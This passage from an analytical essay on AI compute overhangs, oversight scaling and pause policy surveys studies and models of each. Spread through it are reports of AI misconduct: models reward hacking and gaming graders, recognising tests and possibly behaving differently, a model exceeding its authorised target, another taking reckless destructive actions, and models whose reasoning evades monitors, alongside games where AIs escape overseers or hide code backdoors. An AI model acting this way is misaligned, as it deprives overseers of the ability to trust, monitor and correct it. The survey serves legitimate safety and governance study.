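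Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this gap matters with four games between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini. They had many language models play both roles and gave each model a separate rating for each. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H - G) / 400))

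G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of the models' general ability: their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
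|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group of six | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only Guards improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Mainly Guards improve | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column are for an opponent 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability. They assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one large step, but every step has to succeed. Success falls further as the gap grows. The figure for Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

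The games give some reason for optimism, because greater ability often helps the Guard more than the Houdini. Even in Backdoor Code, where it helps the Houdini more, the stronger models were just more likely to write a flaw that worked, and were no better at disguising a working one.

Given these results, the size of each advance matters more than the number of chips. A developer that improves its models in small steps always has a fairly recent one to use as a Guard. If a developer instead uses a large stock of chips to jump to a much stronger system, its best trusted overseer is further behind that system. It could use some of the chips to run more Guards or let them reason for longer, but Engels and colleagues didn't measure how much either would help.

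They also show how a small chance of failure builds up when a developer has to repeat the whole process for each new generation of AI. If each generation has a 1% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 generations. That takes about 34 years if a new generation arrives every six months, but less than six years if one arrives every month. The total risk over 69 generations is the same at both paces, like the danger from training in Gan's equations.

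The success rates are poor forecasts of real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive the Guard. A model that can play an escaping AI in a story may also be unable to escape from a real company. The flaws the models hid were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack could be spread across many files. The debaters always argued against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The success rates also depend on the assumptions that the trends continue in a straight line and that each step in a chain is independent. If all the Guards share a weakness, an opponent that gets past one may get past them all.

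### What happens when training pushes harder on an imperfect measure

Oversight may not improve fast enough. More training could also make models behave worse under the same oversight.

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people prefer. These predictions are imperfect, so a language model optimised too hard for high scores eventually exploits the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which they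 treated as the "true" reward.

One method was to generate many answers and keep the one the small reward model liked best. The true reward then followed:

true reward = d × (α - β × d)

Here d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve that also rose and then fell.

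Larger reward models allowed a higher peak. Increasing the size of the model being trained from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which it peaked or how much it exploited the reward model's errors. In this experiment, the danger came from optimising too far against a weak reward model rather than from training a larger model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. They proved that the true improvement is at most roughly:

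σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

K is the amount of optimisation, equivalent to the square of Gao and colleagues' d. M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to the prompt, and σ is how much the answers vary in quality. Once K exceeds ln(pM), more optimisation brings no reliable benefit and may do harm. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely.

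The amount of safe optimisation grows only with the logarithm of pM. If pM is 1,000, its logarithm is 6.9, and doubling that logarithm takes a pM of a million. A developer would therefore need a thousand times as many comparisons to double the amount of safe optimisation, and the best achievable improvement would rise by only 41%. Compute for optimisation can easily grow faster than the supply of human judgements. AI systems can supply more comparisons, as a 70-billion-parameter model did in these experiments, but any consistent mistakes they make become part of the optimisation target.

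### Reward hacking in newer models

More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning often makes reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which learned mainly from examples, cheated on 0.4% to 0.8% of tasks, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, cheated on 12% to 16%. All of the training after the base differed between the two models, so the gap doesn't measure how much reward hacking each extra unit of reinforcement learning adds.

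*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked cheating by models during training in an environment designed to allow it. After training on examples, Qwen3-8B cheated on 3% of a separate set of programming problems, and reinforcement learning raised the rate to 17%. The rate for a Qwen model specialised in programming rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% at the end.

Model size has a less consistent effect. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. With the better of two rewards, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion, but the other reward remained misleading even for the largest model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak AI grader and found little difference between three model sizes. At the first check, about 39% of the newly awarded credit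 was undeserved, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at every size. However, the larger models earned higher marks from a separate panel of graders.

A developer may therefore get better behaviour by using new chips to train a larger model, but worse behaviour by using them for more reinforcement learning with the same grader. It could use some of the compute to build a better grader, which these studies suggest would matter more than model size.

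### Do larger models know when researchers are testing them?

A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size according to a power law. The researchers looked for signs of this ability in the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The Qwen models did not follow the trend, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous.

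Later work makes a general law relating model size to the ability to tell tests from ordinary use unlikely. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) scored this ability on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as model size increased.

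*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 models could identify which conversations were tests. The best model scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819. Models ten times as large scored only about 0.07 higher on a similar scale, whereas training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. All these models have public weights and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence about how those would score.

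More reinforcement learning seems to make models say more often that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that extending only reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a model said this. Among commercial models, Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. Anthropic reports significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says the model doesn't always say when it is aware.

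Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In one of Nayan and colleagues' experiments, 35 models complied with 18% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12% when they said that the situation was real. On average, then, the models behaved no better when told about a grader than when told the situation was real. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested made a model less likely to act covertly. In such cases, good results may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

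### Capable models that behave better but are harder to read

The newest commercial models suggest that more capable AI does not always behave worse. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor but less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Mythos 5 behaved better than most earlier Claude models, though it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Studies of its internals indicated that it was aware these actions were wrong when it took them.

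OpenAI reports a larger improvement. In its test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the safeguards the company uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Companies also put more work into the safety training of each new model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of compute. But they show that a developer can improve a model's behaviour while capability rises quickly, at least where it knows how to test that behaviour.

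But Astra also made one form of oversight less reliable. A monitor can look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitors might lose this ability. Earlier training relied mostly on text that people had written or judged, which kept models' reasoning readable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result does not encourage clear reasoning in this way, and developers were planning to do far more of it.

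eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's reasoning, compared with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told them to try. It found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text. Extra compute can pay for more monitors, but they will be less useful if the reasoning they read no longer reveals what the model intends.

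*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. Developers could track a score like this during training and stop or change the training if it fell.

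### Random failures and consistent ones

The danger also depends on how models fail. If a model's mistakes vary from run to run, people can catch many of them by running it again and comparing the answers, but this won't reveal the error if the model consistently pursues the wrong goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error by giving models the same task at least 30 times:

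error = bias² + variance

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about safety. They measured the incoherence of the models' errors, which is the share of total error that comes from variance (the random part) rather than bias (the consistent part). In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

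Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but became more random or stayed about the same on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a hidden plan. This makes deliberate takeover somewhat less worrying, but their tasks had clear goals, and they expect a badly specified reward to produce consistent errors, such as reward hacking, even in very capable models.

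Extra compute helps much more with random errors than with systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's error is 1.0, of which 0.8 is variance and 0.2 is bias. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the total to 0.3, but more answers can't bring the total below 0.2. The method also requires a task that the model can attempt more than once, so it can't help after an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a company's records.

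## Would holding back AI development store up a larger jump?

Slowing AI development would give people more time to learn how to control it, but it could also let a compute overhang build up. Some people therefore think it is safer to build advanced AI early, while compute is still scarce.

### The case for moving early

Sam Altman set out this view in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wanted people to encounter a series of steadily more capable systems, so that they could learn from each one and governments could write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought a slow takeoff would be easier to make safe. He reported that many people at OpenAI believed the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because an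 early start would leave less of a compute overhang.

He wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models and to slow down together at critical moments.

A late, slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would also have more years to prepare. Supporters of moving early accept this but think a late takeoff would probably be fast. Chips would be more plentiful by then, and a new chip technology, a surge of investment or the end of a moratorium could suddenly increase the supply. Coordination might also be harder. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI today, and most of them acknowledge the risks, but more companies and governments may join them as building it becomes cheaper.

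The argument also depends on time during the takeoff being more useful than time before it. During the takeoff, researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they will behave. Governments usually regulate in response to events, and people adapt to a technology by using it. If all this is right, it could make sense to reach AGI a year sooner if that made the takeoff several months longer. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a debate about pausing AI, adds that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models.

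### Does moving early use up the spare compute?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt the development of superhuman AI. They respond to the overhang argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page called *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. Their main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds, so abilities can rise suddenly even if compute grows smoothly. Human intelligence developed gradually by human standards, but too quickly for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that make it possible to run thousands of faster and smarter AIs.

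The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about AI, and experiments on whether language models gain abilities suddenly have given mixed results. If AI does gain abilities suddenly at some threshold, a late start would also be dangerous, because AI would cross that threshold with more chips available. Thresholds are therefore a reason to doubt that moving early makes AI safe, but not a reason to think waiting is safer.

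Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that moving early can't remove the overhang, because chips become available whenever a training run ends. Moving early could still make the overhang smaller, because an early developer would have a smaller cluster and fewer other chips to switch to the new model.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more basic objection, about safety research. Developers don't know how to train an AI that reliably cares about what they want, and the two writers doubt that building more AIs as soon as possible will teach them. Some of this research has to happen in order, because each result builds on the last. If the two are right, the years before the takeoff are more valuable than Altman's argument implies.

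Critics also accuse Altman of inconsistency because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but in practice, a company that tries to reach AGI early by buying more chips adds to the stock of hardware that was supposed to stay small.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explores this problem with a simple sum:

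capability = log(money spent on training) + log(operations per dollar) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, reaches a fixed level. A developer that spends more on chips can reach this level with less efficient software, which leaves more software improvements still to be made. During the takeoff, automated researchers can make those improvements much faster than anyone can build data centres, and a larger cluster can run more of these researchers. In the model, using up the available money three times as fast before takeoff raises the peak speed of the takeoff from 24 to 52 factors of ten in effective compute per year. These numbers are only illustrative, since several inputs are arbitrary.

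Pausing software research has a similar effect in this model, because AI then reaches the takeoff level with more hardware and with more software improvements still unused. Leading developers are both improving algorithms and spending more. Reaching the takeoff level early through better algorithms makes the takeoff slower, while reaching it early through spending makes it faster.

One reader objected that the model treats the money available for chips as fixed, when world spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. Developers that wait may therefore have more money available. In the model, early spending makes no difference if takeoff is so far away that developers would have reached their maximum spending by then anyway.

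### Would factories keep making as many chips?

The overhang would grow more slowly if a pause weakened demand for chips. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, expects this effect to be small in a six-month pause, because chipmakers would have little time to change their plans. In a five-year pause, it could be large. Chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so fewer orders would slow those improvements as well as reduce the number of chips made.

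The effect of a pause depends largely on what it covers. If it stopped nearly all AI research, hardware would keep improving but algorithms would not. If it banned only the largest training runs, companies could still sell today's models, which are valuable enough to justify buying more chips, and researchers could keep improving algorithms with smaller experiments. Demand for AI already exceeds the capacity to supply it, so this narrower pause might have little effect on chipmakers.

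### Have other technologies rebounded after a pause?

AI Impacts looked for technologies that had stalled and then caught up with their earlier trend, and found that this was uncommon. The closest example was the land speed record, which partly rebounded after a break, but the rapid progress didn't last, and few people had ever worked on the problem.

Naval rearmament is another possible example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the construction of battleships, but aircraft kept improving. When the United States began building warships in large numbers again, it could build aircraft carriers that used two decades of progress in aviation. By one count, its navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but that count mixes warships with supply vessels and contains large errors. Most other great powers showed no similar rebound, and the United States would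 have built many ships during the war even without the treaty.

A reader of the AI Impacts study questioned whether pauses in other technologies can tell us much about AI. Most technologies improve mainly through direct research, which a pause stops. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The lack of rebounds elsewhere is therefore only mild evidence against a rebound in AI, particularly if a pause covers training but not chipmaking.

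### How much faster would AI develop after a pause?

Gan's equation for the growth of capability, F, gives a rough answer:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5

When compute doubles every six months, research capacity, the last term in the equation, doubles only every 12 months. The other term, φ(F), depends only on how capable AI already is, so the takeoff from F = 0 to F = 1 always takes the same total research capacity, added up over time.

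Set research capacity at the start to 1, so that it is 2^(t/12) after t months. Without a pause, takeoff lasts 18 months and uses:

∫ 2^(t/12) dt from 0 to 18 = (12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 - 1) = 31.7

This is equivalent to 31.7 months of research at the starting capacity. Now suppose that the developer pauses for d months at the start while chips accumulate. It resumes with 2^(d/12) times the capacity, so the length of the takeoff, L, must satisfy:

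2^(d/12) × (2^(L/12) - 1) = 2^1.5 - 1 = 1.828

After a 12-month pause, the first factor is 2, so 2^(L/12) is 1.914 and L is 11.2 months. After a 24-month pause, the first factor is 4, so 2^(L/12) is 1.457 and L is 6.5 months. The table gives these results and the time AI spends in the second half of the capability scale, which accounts for three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario. All the figures are calculated from the paper's equations and assume a single developer with no rivals.

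| Pause at the start | Length of takeoff | End of takeoff | Time in second half of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | Month 18.0 | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 | 1.4 months |

A 12-month pause makes the takeoff faster, but the developer still finishes it 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The faster takeoff therefore makes up a little over half of the lost time.

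By these figures, pausing in Altman's trade gives the developer 12 more months before the takeoff and 6.8 fewer months during it. If all that matters is how much people learn, skipping the pause is better only if they learn at least 1.8 times as much in a month during the takeoff as in a month before it.

The calculation assumes that algorithms don't improve during the pause, so the real speed-up could be larger if the developer keeps improving them. It could also be smaller, because the developer might need months to learn how to use a much larger cluster well.

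### When would a pause still lower the risk?

A faster takeoff need not be more dangerous if people have learned enough beforehand. What developers do during the pause matters more in Gan's equations than how much faster they go afterwards. The next table extends the calculation to the risk of catastrophe, which is 75% in Gan's baseline if there is no pause.

| Safety research during the pause | Risk after 12-month pause | Risk after 24-month pause |
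|---|---|---|
| Gets all the compute for capability research as well | 20% | 4% |
| Continues as usual | 52% | 28% |
| Gets no compute, but people learn from existing systems | 70% | 60% |
| Stops, and nobody learns anything | 87% | 92% |

In the second row, the developer has studied safety for 23.2 months by the end of a 12-month pause and the takeoff that follows, compared with 18 months without a pause. In the last row, it has studied safety for only 11.2 months. Holding back AI increases the danger in this last case, because chips accumulate during the pause without any gain in safety knowledge.

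If the risk without a pause is 25%, a 12-month pause lowers it to 14% when safety research continues as usual, but raises it to 34% when nobody learns anything during the pause.

The developer also doesn't have to use all its new chips when it resumes. After a 12-month pause, it has four times as much compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that it could then repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute, instead of half, and that the risk would fall to 15% if it also did extra safety research during the pause. This would avoid a rebound, but only if competitors or investors don't push the developer to go faster.

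A pause can be harmful if it starts late. Each month of the pause keeps the current system in use, and near the end of the takeoff that system is already dangerous. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts after month 15.9 raises the risk, even if the developer later resumes at the old pace, because by then little future danger remains for the knowledge gained during the pause to reduce.

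Fast progress might also be more dangerous than in Gan's equations. If the monthly danger from training rose with the square of the speed of progress, a 12-month pause with the usual safety research would leave a risk of 59% instead of 52%, which is still below 75%. Fast progress could raise the risk further if it kept people from noticing and correcting a failure.

Rivals could cancel much of the benefit. In Gan's scenario with two countries, the risk is 80% if they race. If both pause for 24 months and use the time for safety research, the risk falls to 7%, assuming the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk falls only to 79%.

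### Slowing down near dangerous capabilities

Calero argues that when a slowdown happens matters more than its total length. Each danger has what he calls a critical window, a range of capability in which AI is close enough to being dangerous for preparation to be especially useful. During this window, safety researchers can experiment on systems similar to the ones they are worried about, and get more help from AI.

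A slowdown adds time in this window only if it is still in force while AI is passing through. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for six months, and the ban ends well before AI enters the window. At best, AI reaches the window later and passes through it at the same speed. If developers are still catching up at that point, AI passes through faster, and people have less time in the window than they would have had without the ban.

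But nobody knows exactly where the window is. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. A driver who can't see the edge has a good reason to brake early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt for similar reasons.

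Calero accepts that a full pause could be right in some circumstances. For example, danger might appear abruptly and without warning, or people might need so long to prepare that even slow progress would be too fast. A pause would also make sense if preparing early were almost as useful as preparing when the danger is near.

#### Why a limit gets harder to enforce

A growing overhang makes a long slowdown harder to maintain, even if nobody plans to end it. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to build a system beyond the limit. They also gain more by doing so, because the extra compute would let them build a more capable system.

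A limit on the number of operations weakens even faster. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10^25 three years from now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same capability, and monitor many more computers.

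If enforcement became too difficult, governments could let AI advance faster or restrict chipmaking and research on algorithms. Calero thinks these restrictions would have serious drawbacks. Closing chip factories would affect medicine, science and ordinary software, and controlling what academics study would be politically difficult.

### A halt or a slowly rising limit?

A rising limit lets developers use some of the new compute as it arrives, so the overhang still grows, but more slowly than during a halt. The limit can also stay in force while AI passes through the dangerous range, and governments can tighten or loosen it as they learn more. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising limit because it avoids the sudden release of compute that follows when a fixed limit expires.

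Suppose that, instead of imposing a 12-month halt, governments let compute for capability research double every 12 months while the total stock of compute keeps doubling every six. Under Gan's equation, research capacity then doubles every 24 months, and the takeoff lasts 22.5 months. The takeoff ends at nearly the same time as it would after the halt, but AI spends 4.2 months in the second half of the capability scale instead of 2.1.

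The limit would also give some protection even if it failed. If it collapsed when AI was halfway up the scale, developers would be using about a third of the compute they would otherwise have put into capability research. They could suddenly use the rest, but the second half of the scale would still take about 2.5 months.

More time in the dangerous range can mean more risk. With the usual share of compute for safety research, the same equations give a risk of 71% for the rising limit and 52% for the halt. Dangerous systems stay in use longer under the rising limit. The equations also assume that safety researchers learn as much in a month at the start as in a month near the end, so they leave out any extra benefit from studying more advanced systems.

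Changing that assumption helps Calero's case less than one might expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers when a developer should take a 12-month pause if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. The best time is still the start, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff. Waiting helps only if early knowledge also loses its value. If half of it becomes useless by the end, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but pausing then instead of at the start lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

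Some safety knowledge probably does become obsolete. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, gives the example of a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned during such a pause. The essay also points out that later systems could do much of the safety research themselves, which might speed it up far more than threefold.

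Its author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-managed ten-year slowdown, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that only limits compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal estimates, and the author helped design the first option. They are still notable because the author also thinks a badly run slowdown could be worse than none, since it could use up political support and leave the world with more "dry tinder", compute that would make a later takeoff faster.

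A lasting halt also has a drawback, since existing AI may already carry some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that total risk is therefore usually lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero. New technology can counter existing dangers, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. This is a general economic argument, so governments can't use it to determine how quickly AI in particular should advance.

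### What evidence would decide the matter?

The disagreement depends partly on whether developers catch up after a pause. AI Impacts contrasts two simple possibilities. In one, developers quickly reach the capability they would have had without the pause. In the other, they resume from where they stopped and progress at the old rate, so every month of pause delays them by a month. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere in between, as it does in the calculation above.

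Researchers could narrow this down by estimating how good GPT-4 would have been if a developer had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, compute was the main thing missing, and developers could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, developers also needed years of experience and better methods. A company could study the same question on a smaller scale by giving one team ten times its usual compute all at once, increasing another team's compute in stages, and comparing their models.

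A pause would also interrupt several sources of AI progress. Developers use new models to earn money, attract skilled staff, collect data from users and help build the next model. If these benefits account for much of recent progress, a developer that stops for two years will be further behind than expected from its supply of chips. Records from companies that have delayed or cancelled large training runs could help show how much these benefits matter.

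The danger of catching up depends on whether and how the restriction ends. Unused compute causes no jump if the limit stays in force and nobody can evade it. But a law might expire, a court might overturn it, or a government might repeal it after seeing a rival make rapid progress. AI Impacts suggests checking how often similar rules have ended suddenly. If most have lasted or ended gradually, the overhang is a weaker reason to oppose a limit.

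Finally, people would need to know how much worse it is for two years of progress to arrive at once, after a two-year wait, than to arrive steadily. That depends largely on how much safety researchers learn from more powerful models. Researchers could test this by developing safety methods on an older model and checking how well they work on a newer one, and by measuring how much faster they solve the same safety problem with the newer model's help. The more the old methods fail and the more the new models help, the stronger the case for letting capability rise slowly and saving most of the delay for later, rather than halting early.

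## Which limits on compute could lower the risk?

Governments that want to slow AI progress need something they can measure and restrict. Most proposals would limit compute. Some would restrict single training runs, and others would restrict a developer's research or the supply of chips. OpenAI has suggested limiting the capability of models instead.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

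Compute is easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the first full statement of the case for regulating compute, gives four reasons. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers because someone has to make and deliver each one. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

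The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that some governments already use these features to control exports of key hardware, which makes compute politically contested. Sastry and colleagues describe many other possibilities, including an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports of large training runs, and controls that would require several parties' permission to start a risky run. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

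Compute may become harder to count. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, AI chips used to share one basic design and improve along predictable lines. Some newer designs keep their memory on the processor or turn a whole silicon wafer into one chip. A regulator who tracked supplies of the usual separate memory chips would learn little about how powerful some of these newer chips are.

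The table groups the main proposals by what they limit. It also gives the step each proposal would weaken in the argument that more chips lead to less control.

| What the rule limits | Example | Link it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing directly, but large models bring legal duties | Thresholds in EU and Californian law | Less time for oversight makes loss of control more likely |
| One training run | No run above 10^27 FLOP | More compute makes capability grow faster, through larger models |
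| A developer's research | At most 15% of its compute for improving models | More compute makes capability grow faster, through research |
| Chips or data centres | A halt to building data centres | More chips make more compute available after a jump |
| A model's capability | A limit on how well it predicts text | Faster growth leaves people less time to test and correct AI |

### Training thresholds in law

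The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

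None of these laws caps compute. Grok 4's training used 50 times as many operations as the EU's threshold and five times as many as California's, and its developer could legally train a model a thousand times larger if it fulfilled the same duties. The duties can help people find a fault in time, but they don't slow capability growth unless a developer delays a model to meet them.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a threshold only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Training compute doesn't measure every risk, but a threshold lets regulators concentrate on the most advanced models and leave universities and small companies alone.

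#### How software progress weakens a threshold

As software improves, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a training run just under California's threshold could match Grok 4 after about 15 months, and one just under the EU's could do so after about three years. If the compute needed only halves each year, the low end of their range, the run under California's threshold could do so after 28 months.

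A compute threshold will probably cover the first model with a dangerous new ability, because that model is likely to come from a company with a great deal of compute. Smaller developers might reach the same ability below the threshold a year or two later, but by then regulators would at least know which ability to look for.

Using a model is also getting much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If that rate continues, a task that takes $1,000 of computing today will cost about $6 in two years.

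Thresholds based on training compute become weaker as models get cheaper to run, because a model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but not the reasoning a finished model does for customers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* expects rapid growth in this kind of reasoning to undermine rules based on training compute. It finds the effect less clear when developers use long reasoning during training. In one possible loop, a model reasons at length, its developer trains it to reach the same answers quickly, and the improved model then reasons at length about harder problems.

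A government could turn a compute threshold into a cap by forbidding any training run above it. This would prevent a developer from suddenly using a large stock of chips to train a much bigger model. But final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, according to Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. Developers could use the rest to find better algorithms, although a cap would slow some of this work because some methods can't be tested properly on small models.

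### Limits on research compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses the term "software overhang" for the algorithms that accumulate while training runs wait for approval. These algorithms could cause a burst of progress when regulators allow a run, and rivals could steal them before then. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project therefore want to limit all the compute used to make models more capable.

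*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the group's most detailed plan. Companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, an outside auditor would check the figures, and capabilities work would get no more than a fixed share of it, such as 15%.

A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the hours, the type of chip, who ran the job and, where relevant, the model and data involved. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people would then decide which jobs counted as capabilities work, which includes training better models, testing new algorithms, preparing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability would also count. Chips that were switched off or waiting as spares would be listed separately as idle.

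Dean and Larsen's longer version suggests a public report every two weeks. The company would publish the totals, its estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities work. It would choose these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. The company could start by including the reports in the safety framework that California already requires. Later, it should include them in documents that carry stronger penalties for false statements, such as its financial disclosures.

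#### How much would a 15% cap slow research?

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and 19% for customers. That is roughly in line with Anthropic's accounts. Downing reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D, and estimated that serving customers took less than a third.

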